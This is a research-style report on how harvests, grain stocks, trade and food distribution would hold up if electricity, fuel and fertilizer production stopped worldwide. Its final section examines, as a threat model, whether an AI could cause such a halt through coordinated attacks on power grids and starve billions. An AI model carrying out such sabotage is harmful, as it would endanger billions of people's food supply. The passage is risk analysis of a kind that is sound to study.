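World totals don't show how the people most at risk are affected. East African farmers get a third of their fertilizer from the Gulf, and officials in Nepal told the UN that farmers there could no longer afford any. The head of the UN task force warned that 45 million people could face severe food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons. The effects of the supply shock are hard to separate from other causes. Food prices in Sudan doubled in six months, for example, but Sudan also has a civil war.

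### Buffers in a blockade and in a worldwide halt

Just before the war, AMIS (2026), which monitors grain markets for the G20, judged that good harvests, varied trade routes and adequate stocks could "absorb moderate shocks". That was correct for 2026, but most of what protected harvests in 2021–22 and 2026 came from places where factories were still running.

The most important protection against these shocks was that producers in other countries could still supply fertilizer. When Europe shut its plants in 2022, it could buy ammonia from countries with cheap gas, and when the Gulf couldn't ship urea in 2026, China and the United States sold more. If production stopped everywhere, there would be no unaffected country to buy from. China's coal-based ammonia plants would not help if the cause were a loss of electricity.

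Money would also lose most of its effect. India used subsidies to outbid farmers elsewhere and keep nitrogen on its fields. In a worldwide halt, a rich government could still buy fertilizer already in warehouses, but no price would bring more to market. The remaining stock would go to the highest bidders, and farmers in poor countries would probably be the first to go without.

At high application rates, yields change little when farmers use slightly less nitrogen, so small cuts were nearly harmless in both shocks, but this would not protect harvests if fertilizer supply stopped completely. Poor countries could also import grain in both periods, as Sri Lanka did, because most exporters had normal harvests.

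If fertilizer production stopped, farmers would still have the nitrogen left in their soil and, in most intensively farmed regions, enough soil phosphate for years. They would also have stored grain and the fertilizer that dealers and factories already held. Those fertilizer stocks are largest just before spring planting.

Sharing the stored nitrogen evenly would help a great deal. If the world held three months' worth and governments spread it over a full year of crops, each field would get a quarter of its usual rate. On the general curve, yields would eventually fall by about a third, compared with 47–62% on fields that got none. Governments would have to start rationing before anyone knew how long the halt would last, and stop the first farmers to plant from using their full rate. Stocks much larger than three months' worth are unlikely because factories have little room to store urea.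 When their ships couldn't leave, most Gulf producers had to slow their plants within months to keep urea from piling up.

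## What do global models predict if all the inputs stop at once?

In the fertilizer shocks of 2021–22 and 2026, most farmers still had fuel, pesticides and working pumps. If electricity and the industries that need it stopped worldwide for years, farmers would lose all of these as well as fertilizer. Field trials can't reproduce that, so the estimates come from models and historical comparisons. Moersdorf and colleagues predict that average yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year and by 35–48% once stocks ran out. An earlier estimate was 60%. The 35–48% estimate is probably too low, mainly because the model understates how much yields depend on nitrogen and assumes that farmers could still work all their land.

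Such a loss could follow a severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyber-attacks on many power grids at once, or a pandemic deadly enough to keep people away from work. It could last for years because manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and each one takes 12–24 months even in normal times. The predictions don't apply to a shorter outage. Florian Jehn, who worked on the model, said in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024) that many of the worst predictions would not come true if the power returned within a few months.

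### A comparison of places

The model does not simulate growing plants. It compares yields in places where farmers use many inputs with yields in places where they use few. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across and studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein people eat. For each crop they fitted a regression, a formula that relates yield to several influences at once:

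ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machines + terms for climate and soil

Nitrogen here includes manure, and "machines" is either 0 or 1. The regression finds the values of b that best match yields from around 2010. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects of different inputs multiply.

Moersdorf and colleagues compared yields at the highest and lowest amounts of each input in the data. Going from the highest to the lowest amount of irrigation cuts maize yields by up to 40%, and the same change in machines cuts soybean yields by 36%. Wheat yields fall by 45% for nitrogen and 39% for pesticides. The paper gives two figures for nitrogen's effect on rice, 45% and 18%. The 18% probably belongs to maize, the only crop for which the passage has no other nitrogen figure.

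### The two phases

In phase 1, the first year, powered irrigation stops at once, but tractors and combines run normally on stored diesel. Farmers share out the remaining fertilizer, so each grid square gets 12% of its usual rate, or about six weeks' worth. The 12% is the nitrogen surplus FAO had projected for 2020 (14.5 million tonnes) divided by projected use (118.8 million tonnes). The surplus is a forecast, so the real amount in warehouses could be quite different. Farmers also have about a tenth of their usual pesticides.

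People slaughter most livestock for food in the first year and keep only draft cattle, one for every 5 hectares. Each animal's manure contains about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, so each hectare gets about 8 kg.

Phase 2 begins in the second year, when the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel are gone. Crops get the 8 kg from manure and whatever irrigation water flows without a pump, and people and animals do all the work.

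The table gives the average losses. The last row weights the crops by their harvests around 2010. The tonnages come from Mörsdorf (2021), *Simulating potential yield if industry is disabled*, the master's thesis that contains the first version of the model.

| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss from the second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
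| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| All four, by weight | 31% | 44% |

Soybeans hardly need nitrogen fertilizer, so they lose little yield until the machines stop. Rice loses almost as much yield in the first year as in later years, because the pumps stop and most of the nitrogen runs out at the start.

Losses are largest where farmers use the most inputs. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% afterwards, while Europe and South America lose about 25% in the first year and 44% afterwards. Averaged over both phases, Asia loses 32% and Africa 26%. Some farming regions, such as central Europe, lose up to 75%. In the first year, maize yields fall sharply in only a few areas, including the central United States, southern Brazil and the Nile region. From the second year, the heavy losses spread to areas including Argentina, South Africa, Ukraine and northern China.

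People can still be short of food where the percentage loss is small. A maize field that drops from 10 tonnes per hectare to 5 still produces more than one that drops from 2 tonnes to 1.5. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that organic farming and other low-input methods could make the food system more resilient, but acknowledge that organic farms may need more land. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University who did not work on the study, told Advanced Science News that organic agriculture "is not the solution" and argued that farmers respond to economic incentives.

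### Nitrogen has too little effect

The formula multiplies the yield by the same factor for each kilogram of nitrogen, so each kilogram adds slightly more grain than the one before, whereas in field trials each adds less.

The total effect is also too small. For wheat, the 45% loss is for a field that goes from the highest rate in the data to the lowest, presumably close to zero. In Mörsdorf's version, the highest rate was about 380 kg per hectare. If it was the same in the later model, a wheat field that gets 180 kg and then gets none loses

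1 − 0.55^(180 ÷ 380) = 25%

The long-term trials that van Grinsven and colleagues combined imply a 62% loss for such a field. For a field that gets 60 kg, the model predicts a 9% loss, while the trials imply 47%.

The nitrogen map is probably part of the reason. It spreads national fertilizer totals over the land, and each value covers an area as large as 36 of the model's squares. If the map puts fertilizer in the wrong place, some high yields are paired with low nitrogen rates, which makes the link between the two look weaker in the regression.

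Farmers who use a lot of nitrogen also tend to have machines, pesticides and irrigation, which makes it hard to tell the effects apart. The 2021 version included phosphorus too, and it estimated that nitrogen slightly lowered maize yields and phosphorus lowered wheat yields. Neither is likely to be true. The regression could not separate the two because farmers usually apply them together, so Moersdorf and colleagues dropped phosphorus. This barely changed the predicted losses, which suggests that the total loss predicted for all inputs is more reliable than the share attributed to each one.

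This confusion between inputs matters most for the first year. If the model attributes some of nitrogen's effect to machines, it predicts that this part of the yield will last as long as the machines run, and so underestimates the first-year loss.

### No nitrogen left over in the soil

Another flaw has the opposite effect, overstating the first-year loss. Most squares with little nitrogen have had little for decades, so their soils have already adjusted. When fertilizer is cut in the model, the yield drops at once to the normal level for those squares. The model cannot show yields falling over several harvests as the nitrogen from earlier fertilizer runs out, and its losses stop growing after the second year.

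The model underestimates nitrogen's effect on yield and leaves out the nitrogen already in the soil. For well-fertilized wheat, the first error seems to matter more, even at first. Wheat plots in English commercial fields lost 45% of their yield in the first year without nitrogen fertilizer, compared with the 25% the model predicts.

### Yields that fit badly

Regressions of this kind tend to predict yields that are too high where actual yields are lowest and too low where they are highest. The lowest maize yield that Mörsdorf's formula predicts under present conditions is 680 kg per hectare, while the lowest in the data is 27 kg. For places with such low yields, the formula predicts more maize without inputs than farmers harvest now. Mörsdorf and colleagues reasonably consider these gains unrealistic and set them to zero, but this makes the average loss too large.

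Suppose two squares use the same inputs, and the formula gives each a yield of 4 tonnes per hectare with the inputs and 3.5 without them, a loss of 12.5%. Their real yields are 3 and 5 tonnes. Comparing the formula's 3.5 tonnes with these real yields gives a gain of half a tonne in the first square and a loss of 1.5 tonnes in the second. Setting the gain to zero leaves 6.5 of the original 8 tonnes, a loss of 19%.

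Mörsdorf calculated the losses with and without the gains. Removing the gains added 5–9 percentage points to the first-year losses and 2–5 points to the later ones. The same problem makes the most extreme local losses unreliable, because in squares with unusually high yields, part of the predicted fall is just the difference between the real yield and the yield the formula gives for normal conditions.

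The African figure is the least reliable of the regional results. Many farmers there buy few inputs and would lose little, but the model also predicts no loss in places where it overestimates today's yields. It leaves out many African grid squares because the maps of pesticides and machinery don't cover them. African farmers who do use some fertilizer would probably lose more than the model predicts, because it underestimates the effect of small amounts of nitrogen.

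Moersdorf and colleagues describe the overall fit as good, with a McFadden's ρ² ranging from 0.32 for soybeans to 0.47 for maize. They cite a guideline that 0.2–0.4 is excellent, but it comes from a paper about how people choose to travel, so it is a doubtful standard for crop yields. They also checked the formula on a random fifth of the squares, which they had held out from fitting. This is an easy test, because neighbouring squares have similar values and most of the test squares had close neighbours among those used to fit the formula.

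### Pesticides and pumps

The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% if the most heavily sprayed fields got no pesticides, which is almost certainly wrong. The pesticide map extrapolates American application rates for 20 chemicals to the rest of the world, which is a poor basis for estimating what Asian rice farmers spray. Farmers may also spray more where pests are worse, which would make pesticides look harmful. Removing this apparent harm would raise the long-term loss for rice from 35% to at most about 41%.

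Pesticides have little effect on maize and soybeans in the model either. Oerke and Dehne estimated that maize harvests would fall by 49% and soybean harvests by 43% if farmers lost all crop protection, including hoeing. Even if farmers could still control most weeds, the model's losses for these two crops look too low. The model may overstate the loss for wheat, since its maximum of 39% is above Oerke and Dehne's 30%.

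The model probably underestimates how much yield deserts would lose without irrigation and overestimates the loss in wet regions. Its formula cuts the yield of fully irrigated maize by the same share in Egypt, where there is almost no rain, as in a country where rain supplies most of the water. Squares that the soil map classes as "irrigated soils" also seem to keep that class and its higher yields after the pumps stop. However, the model probably overstates first-year losses by stopping diesel pumps along with electric ones, since some farmers would still have fuel.

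### Workers, seed and transport

The model predicts yields and assumes that farmers keep harvesting the same land. In the places without machines that it uses for comparison, people already have the oxen, tools and skills to farm without them. From the second year, it in effect treats Nebraska as one of these places. But Nebraska would have too few people to farm its maize by hand, so many fields could go unsown or unharvested. This could be the model's most serious omission for the big grain exporters. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that losses would be higher if people could not make and distribute enough hand and animal-drawn tools.

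They also had no world map of crop varieties or seed supply. If farmers had to sow seed saved from hybrid maize, the long-term loss for maize would rise from 48% to about 61%, assuming a 29% lower yield on 85% of the crop. This extra loss would start once farmers had used up the seed already in store.

In the model, transport works well enough for every farmer to get the same fraction of the usual fertilizer. In reality, farms near a warehouse might get most of it, and the total harvest would then be smaller than if farmers shared it evenly.

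Some omissions make the losses look too large, because farmers could plant more beans and clover, change their rotations, control pests in other ways and use human waste as fertilizer. But Moersdorf and colleagues judge that most of what they left out would make the losses worse.

The table shows which way each flaw probably pushes the predicted loss.

| Flaw | First year | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
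| Nitrogen has too little effect | too low | too low |
| No nitrogen left over in the soil | too high | too high for a few years |
| Gains set to zero | too high | too high |
| Pesticides raise rice yields | too low | too low |
| No shortage of workers, tools or skills | little effect | too low |
| No loss from saved seed | little effect | too low |
| Remaining fertilizer reaches everyone | too low | no effect |
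| Farmers don't adapt | little effect | too high |

The first-year loss prediction could therefore be too high or too low. The later one is more likely to be too low. It is an average loss of 44% from stopping every input, but a field that now gets only 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare would eventually lose 47% from a lack of nitrogen alone.

### The 60% estimate

In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, about 60% below today's. They based this on earlier literature rather than a regression. Mörsdorf notes that they called this figure conservative, and describes the regression model's results as optimistic. Denkenberger worked on both studies, but they use different methods.

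On this assumption, the fall in yields depends on the baseline. Mörsdorf cites data showing that staple yields have at least quadrupled since before the Industrial Revolution, so a return to pre-industrial yields would be a loss of at least 75%.

Pre-industrial yields are also an imperfect guide. Today's farmers have better varieties of wheat and rice, and many have decades' worth of phosphate in their soil. Pre-industrial farmers had trained animals, suitable tools and crop rotations that supplied some nitrogen, which would take years to rebuild. A 60% fall is a plausible but rough long-term estimate, and it fits the field trials better than a 44% fall does.

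Cole and colleagues also conclude that methods that need no industry could make up for the loss and feed everyone several times over. This is presumably the technical maximum. One low-tech idea in this line of research is to extract nutrients from leaves, which people would have to start doing on an enormous scale within months.

### What would happen to food trade?

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used the model's phase 2 losses to estimate how much less food countries could import. They started with the trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans in 2022 and kept only the largest quarter of the flows between pairs of countries, which carry most of the food. They then cut each country's exports to every importer by the same percentage as its yields fell.

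They conclude that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports. The results for individual crops are mostly at the lower end of that range or below it. Most countries would lose 20–30% of their wheat and rice imports and 20–40% of their soybean imports, though some in Africa and Europe would lose 40–60% of their wheat imports. Russia would export slightly more wheat than the United States or Canada, probably because its farmers use fewer inputs.

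Most countries would keep trading with the same partners, because the losses are fairly even around the world. The study compares this with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In the war scenario, average yields fall by a similar amount, but cold ruins harvests in several of the main exporting countries, and most countries lose 50–100% of their imports.

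A country's losses are largest where its harvest is largest, because the best farmland usually gets the most inputs. To match the nuclear war data, Jehn and colleagues averaged the losses over all of a country's grid squares, counting poor land as much as good land. This probably understates the fall in exports.

Exports would also be unlikely to shrink in proportion to the harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. If its harvest falls by 44%, the model still has it exporting 17 million tonnes, leaving 39 million for its own use, little more than half of what it used before. Its government might well ban exports, or it could keep exporting if people stopped feeding grain to animals, a change that would matter most in the United States. Jehn and colleagues leave out export bans and describe their results as the minimum change to expect.

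They also assume that ships keep running, while Moersdorf and colleagues assume that world trade largely ends for lack of transport. People might convert some ships to sail or run some engines on wood gas, but probably not enough of either in the first year or two. Countries that import most of their grain could then lose nearly all of those imports, even if their own farmers used few inputs and harvested almost as much as before.

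## How many harvests would the fall take, and how long would stored food last?

The model by Moersdorf and colleagues has two steps, the first year of a halt and all later years, and doesn't specify when in the year the halt begins. That date would determine which crops were in the fields, how much fertilizer dealers held and how much grain was in store. The example below covers two halts, one beginning on 1 March 2027, just before farmers in the northern hemisphere plant their spring crops, and one beginning on 1 November 2027, when they have harvested most of the year's grain.

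### Assumptions

On the chosen day, all power grids, refineries, and fertilizer and pesticide factories worldwide stop permanently. The weather is normal, there is no war, and farmers keep farming as well as they can. "Low" and "high" refer to the size of the harvest.

- Diesel lasts 195 days in the low case, because farms share it with trucks. In the high case governments reserve it for farms and it lasts 16 months.
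- Farmers and dealers hold 12% of a year's nitrogen fertilizer. In the high case for March they hold 25%, since stocks peak before spring planting.
- Electric pumps stop at once. Diesel pumps run while there is fuel.
- Pesticides run out within the first season, and farmers then weed with hoes and tractor-drawn cultivators.
- Seed for the next spring is already in store. After that, most maize growers sow seed saved from hybrids.
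- Losses from different inputs multiply.

In the tables, each range is the percentage of normal production that remains after one kind of loss, with the low case first. The last column is the product of these ranges. The ranges are judgements based on the field trials, the models and North Korea's experience, and the results are no more reliable than those judgements.

### A halt on 1 March

| Crop | Nitrogen | Water | Weeds and pests | Seed | Field work | Harvest |
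| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already in the ground | 80–95 | 88–95 | 95–98 | 100 | 100 | 67–88 |
| First full season (sown from spring 2027) | 60–75 | 86–93 | 83–95 | 100 | 85–100 | 36–66 |
| Second season (from spring 2028) | 50–60 | 84–91 | 80–92 | 90–95 | 70–95 | 21–45 |
| Fifth season (from spring 2031) | 40–55 | 84–91 | 85–95 | 90–95 | 85–100 | 22–45 |

Crops that depend on pumped water suffer first. Within a week or two, dry-season rice in Bangladesh and wheat on the North China Plain begin to run short of water where no canal reaches them. Most Indian wheat loses little because it is only weeks from harvest. Farmers in rainy regions see no change in their fields yet.

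Winter wheat, sown the previous autumn, normally gets most of its nitrogen fertilizer in March and April. Only growers who already have this fertilizer on the farm can expect a nearly normal crop. Maize in Argentina and South Africa has already had its nitrogen and needs only fuel for the harvest.

In the first full season, most of the loss comes from the shortage of nitrogen fertilizer. English wheat kept 55% of its yield in the first year without nitrogen fertilizer and Nebraska maize kept 71%, though in this scenario farmers still have a little to spread. In the low case, the 195 days of diesel also run out on 12 September, as the American maize harvest is starting. In the high case, diesel lasts until July 2028, enough for that harvest and one more spring planting.

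By the second season the soil has lost much of the nitrogen left by earlier fertilizer, which lowers yields, and planting saved maize seed lowers them a little more. The largest difference between the low and high cases is now field work. The low case assumes that people fail to sow or harvest 30% of the crop, mostly in places like Nebraska with a lot of land and few people.

The fifth season's harvest comes out almost the same as the second's. Soil nitrogen is still falling, but people have had time to train oxen, make tools, move to the countryside and plant more beans and clover. These improvements could well come more slowly, in which case the third and fourth harvests would be the worst.

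Multiplying probably exaggerates the losses somewhat, because a crop short of nitrogen has less to lose from a water shortage. Under a strict law of the minimum, only the scarcest input would limit the yield, and in the second season that is nitrogen. The harvest would then be 35–57% of normal, including the loss from field work.

Moersdorf and colleagues predict 69% of normal yields in the first year and 56% afterwards, while Cole and colleagues assume 40%. *How catastrophes impact access to food*, by ALLFED, a non-profit that studies food supply in disasters, gives a fall of up to 48%. The Moersdorf model gives the same loss for maize and wheat, so ALLFED's figure is probably not a separate estimate.

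### A halt on 1 November

| Crop | Nitrogen | Water | Weeds and pests | Seed | Field work | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already in the ground | 65–80 | 80–90 | 90–97 | 100 | 85–100 | 40–70 |
| First full season (sown from spring 2028) | 55–70 | 84–93 | 80–95 | 100 | 75–100 | 28–62 |
| Second season (from spring 2029) | 50–60 | 84–91 | 80–92 | 90–95 | 70–90 | 21–43 |
| Fifth season (from spring 2032) | 40–55 | 84–91 | 85–95 | 90–95 | 85–100 | 22–45 |

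The crops in the ground do much worse than after a March halt. Indian farmers are just sowing their wheat, which will need pumped water all winter. Wheat in Europe, China and the United States is still months from its main nitrogen application, and by then the fertilizer factories will have been shut all winter, when they would normally be building up stocks for spring.

Diesel runs out on 14 May 2028 in the low case. Many farmers have planted their maize by then, but nobody has fuel to harvest the wheat in June and July. In the high case, diesel lasts until the end of February 2029, just before spring planting.

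So a halt after the harvest makes the next two harvests smaller, but people start with far more grain in store.

### Harvests and food needs

To compare these harvests with what people need, take FAO's 3,000 million tonnes of cereals for 2026 as normal, and assume 8.3 billion people who each eat 2,200 kilocalories a day, grain that provides 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and 13% waste. If people ate nothing but grain, they would need

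8.3 billion × 2,200 × 365 ÷ 3,500 ÷ 0.87 = 2,190 million tonnes a year

which is 73% of a normal harvest, or about 180 million tonnes a month. But people would also have potatoes, cassava, beans, vegetables and milk from grazing animals. If these supplied 700 kilocalories a day, a little under half of what foods other than grain supply now, the need would drop to 1,490 million tonnes, or 50% of a normal harvest.

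The next table assumes that crops already in the ground make up a third of a year's grain and later sowings the rest.

| Harvest as a share of normal | First 12 months | Second 12 months | Fifth season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt on 1 March | 46–73% | 26–52% | 22–45% |
| Halt on 1 November | 32–65% | 23–49% | 22–45% |
| Needed | 50–73% | 50–73% | 50–73% |

In the high cases, the first year's harvest could feed everyone if other foods held up and animals got no grain. From the second year, the harvest would barely be enough even under those conditions, and in the low cases it would cover roughly a third to a half of the need. People would have to make up the rest from stored food.

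### How much grain is in store?

Carry-over stocks are the grain left just before the new harvest arrives. FAO forecasts that they will total 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the 2026/27 seasons, up 20 million tonnes over the season, according to *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

Stocks are lowest at that point because farmers gather a crop over a few weeks and people use it all year. USDA's *Grain Stocks* (2026) reports that 5.29 billion bushels (134 million tonnes) of American maize were in store on 1 June 2026, after buyers had used 3.74 billion since 1 March. The March stock was therefore about 9 billion bushels. At the same rate of use, only about 1.5 billion would be left by September.

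Harvests come at different times in different countries, and FAO adds up each country's stocks at the end of its own season. The world therefore always has more than 980 million tonnes in store. It uses about 248 million tonnes a month. On 1 March the next harvest of each crop is on average about five months away, and on 1 November about eight, judging by the main crop calendars. This gives

1 March: 980 + 5 × 248 = about 2,200 million tonnes

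1 November: 980 + 8 × 248 = about 3,000 million tonnes

Writers on food security often say that the world has 4 to 7 months of food in reserve. Both ends of that range fit FAO's carry-over figure, but they answer different questions:

| How people use the 980 million tonnes | Months it lasts |
| --- | --- |
| As now, including feed and fuel | 4.0 |
| As food only, at 2,200 kilocalories with 13% waste | 5.4 |
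| As food only, at 2,100 kilocalories with no waste | 6.5 |
| The same, plus 72 million tonnes of soybeans | 7.1 |

The size of the stocks is uncertain. In AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), USDA's forecast for combined wheat, maize and rice stocks is about 130 million tonnes, or 15%, lower than FAO's. Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*, use USDA's stocks for 2023 to estimate that wheat, rice, maize and soybean stocks equalled 22% of a year's production in calories, or 2.6 months' worth. Shops, warehouses and kitchens hold more food, probably a few weeks' worth, but nobody counts it regularly.

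China has about half of the world's reserves. In FAO's September forecast, China held 45% of the wheat stocks, 50% of the maize and 49% of the rice, about 420 million tonnes in all. If used only as food, that would last its 1.4 billion people nearly 14 months. The remaining 560 million tonnes, which include the wheat stranded in Russia and Ukraine, would last everyone else less than four months.

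### Feed, fuel crops and herds

People eat well under half of the grain they grow. Animals eat roughly 1,080 million tonnes a year, judging by the forecast in FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) that feed use will fall by 6.5 million tonnes, or 0.6%, this season. Some of the rest becomes fuel ethanol, which is made mainly from maize. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) put "other uses" of maize, barley and similar grains at 413.8 million tonnes in 2025/26, but that includes starch, beer, seed and losses as well as fuel.

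| Source | Amount, million tonnes | Months of food for the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year's feed grain, from a normal harvest | 1,080 | 6 |
| A year's other uses of coarse grains | 414 | 2.3 at most |
| All livestock, if people could preserve the meat | about 390 | 1.4 |
| All livestock, if they could preserve 30% of it | about 120 | 0.4 |
| A year's fish, farmed and wild | 200 | 0.3 |

Adding the first two rows to the stocks would count some grain twice, because feed grain is already part of each year's harvest and of the grain in store. Feed and the other uses together take about half of the world's grain, so ending both could offset the loss of about half the harvest, but no more.

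Each month that farmers keep feeding their animals as usual uses up about two weeks' food for the whole world, before subtracting the meat, milk and eggs the animals provide in return.

The meat estimate is rough. It assumes that all the world's livestock would yield about as much meat as farmers produce in a year, and that a kilogram of meat provides 2,000 kilocalories. Agriland's *FAO* gives annual production as 391.3 million tonnes for 2026. Fish provides even less energy, about 700 kilocalories per kilogram of live weight, and most fishing boats need diesel.

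Americans have far more livestock per person. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that the country's cattle, pigs and chickens could feed its people for 165 days. Even with the power on, slaughterhouses and cold stores could handle only about 30% of the calories in time, so spoilage and waste would cut that to 44 days. Without refrigeration, people could slaughter animals gradually and eat the meat fresh, or salt and dry it, but pigs and chickens would keep eating grain until they were slaughtered. Cattle and sheep can live on grass, and farmers would need many of the cattle to pull ploughs, so slaughtering all of them would be a mistake.

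### How long would the store last on paper?

Take the March halt with low harvests, and suppose that people live on grain alone and stop using it for anything else on the first day. In million tonnes, the store at the end of each year is

first year: 2,200 + 1,390 − 2,190 = 1,400

second year: 1,400 + 780 − 2,190 = −10

so the grain lasts about two years. After a November halt it lasts about 26 months, because the larger store makes up for the smaller harvests. With high harvests and 700 kilocalories a day from other foods, the store would still hold about 3,000 million tonnes after two years, and would then shrink by only about 140 million a year. Some of that grain would rot long before anyone ate it.

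If people kept using grain as they do now, the store would run out around the middle of 2028 after a March halt with low harvests. Ending the use of grain for feed and fuel would make it last until early 2029.

These results mean that even in the low case, the world would have enough food for at least the first year of a complete halt if it were shared equally. But North Korea's famine suggests that people can starve even when the total is just about sufficient.

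### Grain that people could not reach or eat

Food would be much harder to share equally without power. Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015) argue in *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* that a resilient food supply needs working production and distribution systems as well as the food itself.

Organising grain deliveries to cities might be harder than finding enough diesel for the trucks. A city of 10 million people living on grain needs about 7,200 tonnes a day, or 290 truckloads of 25 tonnes. If each truck drives 500 km and back at 35 litres per 100 km, the deliveries use about 100,000 litres of diesel a day. Supplying all 4.8 billion city dwellers this way would take some 18 billion litres a year, roughly a tenth of the world's stored diesel. Governments would have to get the fuel out of the depots, reserve it for grain, find drivers and tell them where to go, mostly without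 telephones, and most would probably need more than a month to do it.

The grain is also scattered. On 1 June, 56% of America's stored maize was on farms. Truck drivers would have to collect it from many sites, and farmers might not want to sell it for worthless money.

Countries trade around 504 million tonnes of cereals each year, 17% of what the world uses. If shipping stopped, importing countries would have only their own harvests and stocks. Even if shipping continued, governments with large stocks would probably keep the grain at home. In Zhu and colleagues' model, countries can use only a fifth of their stocks against a shock, and a country that draws on its stocks can't increase its exports. A fifth of the world's 980 million tonnes of stocks would last about one month.

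Zhu and colleagues find that food supplies are least robust in small islands and other economies that depend heavily on imports, and most robust in North Korea, because it trades so little. This ranking measures exposure to losses abroad, not whether people have enough to eat. The shocks they consider also never exceed 1% of world production, so the ranking might change in a halt that reduced harvests everywhere.

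Most of the grain also has to be processed before anyone can eat it, and mills run on electricity. A family of five that could find a hand mill grinding 2 kg an hour would spend nearly two hours a day making flour. They could instead boil whole wheat or maize, but that takes longer and uses more fuel, and city dwellers without gas or electricity may have little to burn. Much of the world's rice is stored in the husk, and people would have to pound it by hand. People who eat little besides maize can develop pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3), unless they first soak the grain in limewater or ash, which makes the vitamin available.

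Losses in storage would reduce the total further. Large silos rely on electric fans to keep grain cool and dry, and on augers and conveyors to move it. If the halt came in November, some American maize would still be damp, and without dryers it could go mouldy in the spring. Dry wheat would last for years in a building that kept out rats and rain.

In the United States, the amount of food in storage could be far greater than the amount people could use. Richards estimates that the country's food stocks could feed its people for 21–22 months in September and almost 70 months in December, if they rationed food, wasted less and ate the crops normally used for feed and fuel. These figures assume that industry and transport still work. In a blackout, a family on an Iowa farm might have years' worth of maize next to the house, while people in New York might depend on whatever the first trucks brought.

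## Could an AI stop these inputs everywhere for long enough?

The March and November halts are thought experiments. Nothing has ever stopped electricity, fuel and fertilizer production worldwide, even for a day. For an AI to cause a halt that starved billions of people, four conditions would have to hold:

- The halt reaches most of the producing countries at about the same time.
- It outlasts the stocks of fuel, fertilizer and food.
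- Engineers can't repair the equipment or run it by hand.
- Farmers and governments can't adapt fast enough.

Few writers have traced how an AI could cause harvests to fail, and work on AI risk tends to list infrastructure failure as a danger without estimating its effect on food. *Dark Speculation* (2025) names the coordinated failure of power stations and grids as one of four illustrative kinds of AI catastrophe, and describes the size of the possible losses as unknown. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, lists cascading infrastructure failure among the scenarios in which AI makes civilization more fragile without taking it over.

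Some food supply researchers discuss cyberattacks as a possible cause of global infrastructure loss. Moersdorf and colleagues list globally coordinated attacks, but note that cyberattacks so far have been fairly limited. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues call it "conceivable" that a coordinated attack on many grids could stop industry worldwide. Both groups seem to have mainly human attackers in mind.

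In the best-known sceptical study, a team at RAND, an American research organization, examined in 2025 whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any AI to kill them all. The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Pathogens or extreme artificial warming could in principle kill everyone, but only if the AI overcame major obstacles. The study didn't treat a loss of food or power as a separate threat.

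### Reaching most countries

A partial halt would do much less damage than a complete one. If half of the world's ammonia production survived and governments shared the fertilizer evenly, yields would eventually fall by 16–22% from the lack of nitrogen, based on the general response curve. Animals eat about 36% of the world's grain, so feeding them less could offset that loss. In practice, countries with working factories would probably keep most of the fertilizer, but they would then have nearly normal harvests and perhaps grain to sell.

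Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish two ways that many services could fail together. The services might share a weakness, or the failure of one might bring down others that depend on it. North Korea's decline after it lost Soviet oil was of the second kind, but it took several years and stayed within one country.

Past cyberattacks provide little evidence that an attack could stop these inputs worldwide. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, examined a database of 873 cyber incidents from 2005 to 2023 and found only eight attacks on energy infrastructure that involved sabotage or the destruction of data. The best-known attacks caused no lasting disruption, and the damage was often reversible. Even the North American blackout of 2003, which was not a cyberattack, affected about 50 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

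This record has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. After a regional outage, repair crews and spare parts can come from places that still have power, but they could not if every region failed at once. The database also ends before 2026, when AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders can use the same models to fix those flaws, and Sienicki and Sienicki think the balance between attackers and defenders depends on the abilities of both.

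Specialists don't rule out a catastrophic global malware attack. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports on a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts by CyberCube and Munich Re. But malware could do enormous damage worldwide without stopping power stations and factories for years.

### Days, a planting season or years

| Length of the halt | Harvests | Food |
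| --- | --- | --- |
| Days | Little loss, except where crops urgently need pumped water | Shops in cities run low |
| Weeks | Some irrigated crops fail in dry regions | Cities depend on emergency deliveries |
| One planting season | One poor harvest | Enough grain worldwide if animals eat much less of it, but hunger where deliveries fail |
| Two years or more | Second year's harvest 23–52% of normal | Grain stores may run out |

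A halt of a few months can ruin a harvest even if it ends before planting. A halt from October to March, when fertilizer factories normally build up stocks, would leave northern farmers short of nitrogen in the spring.

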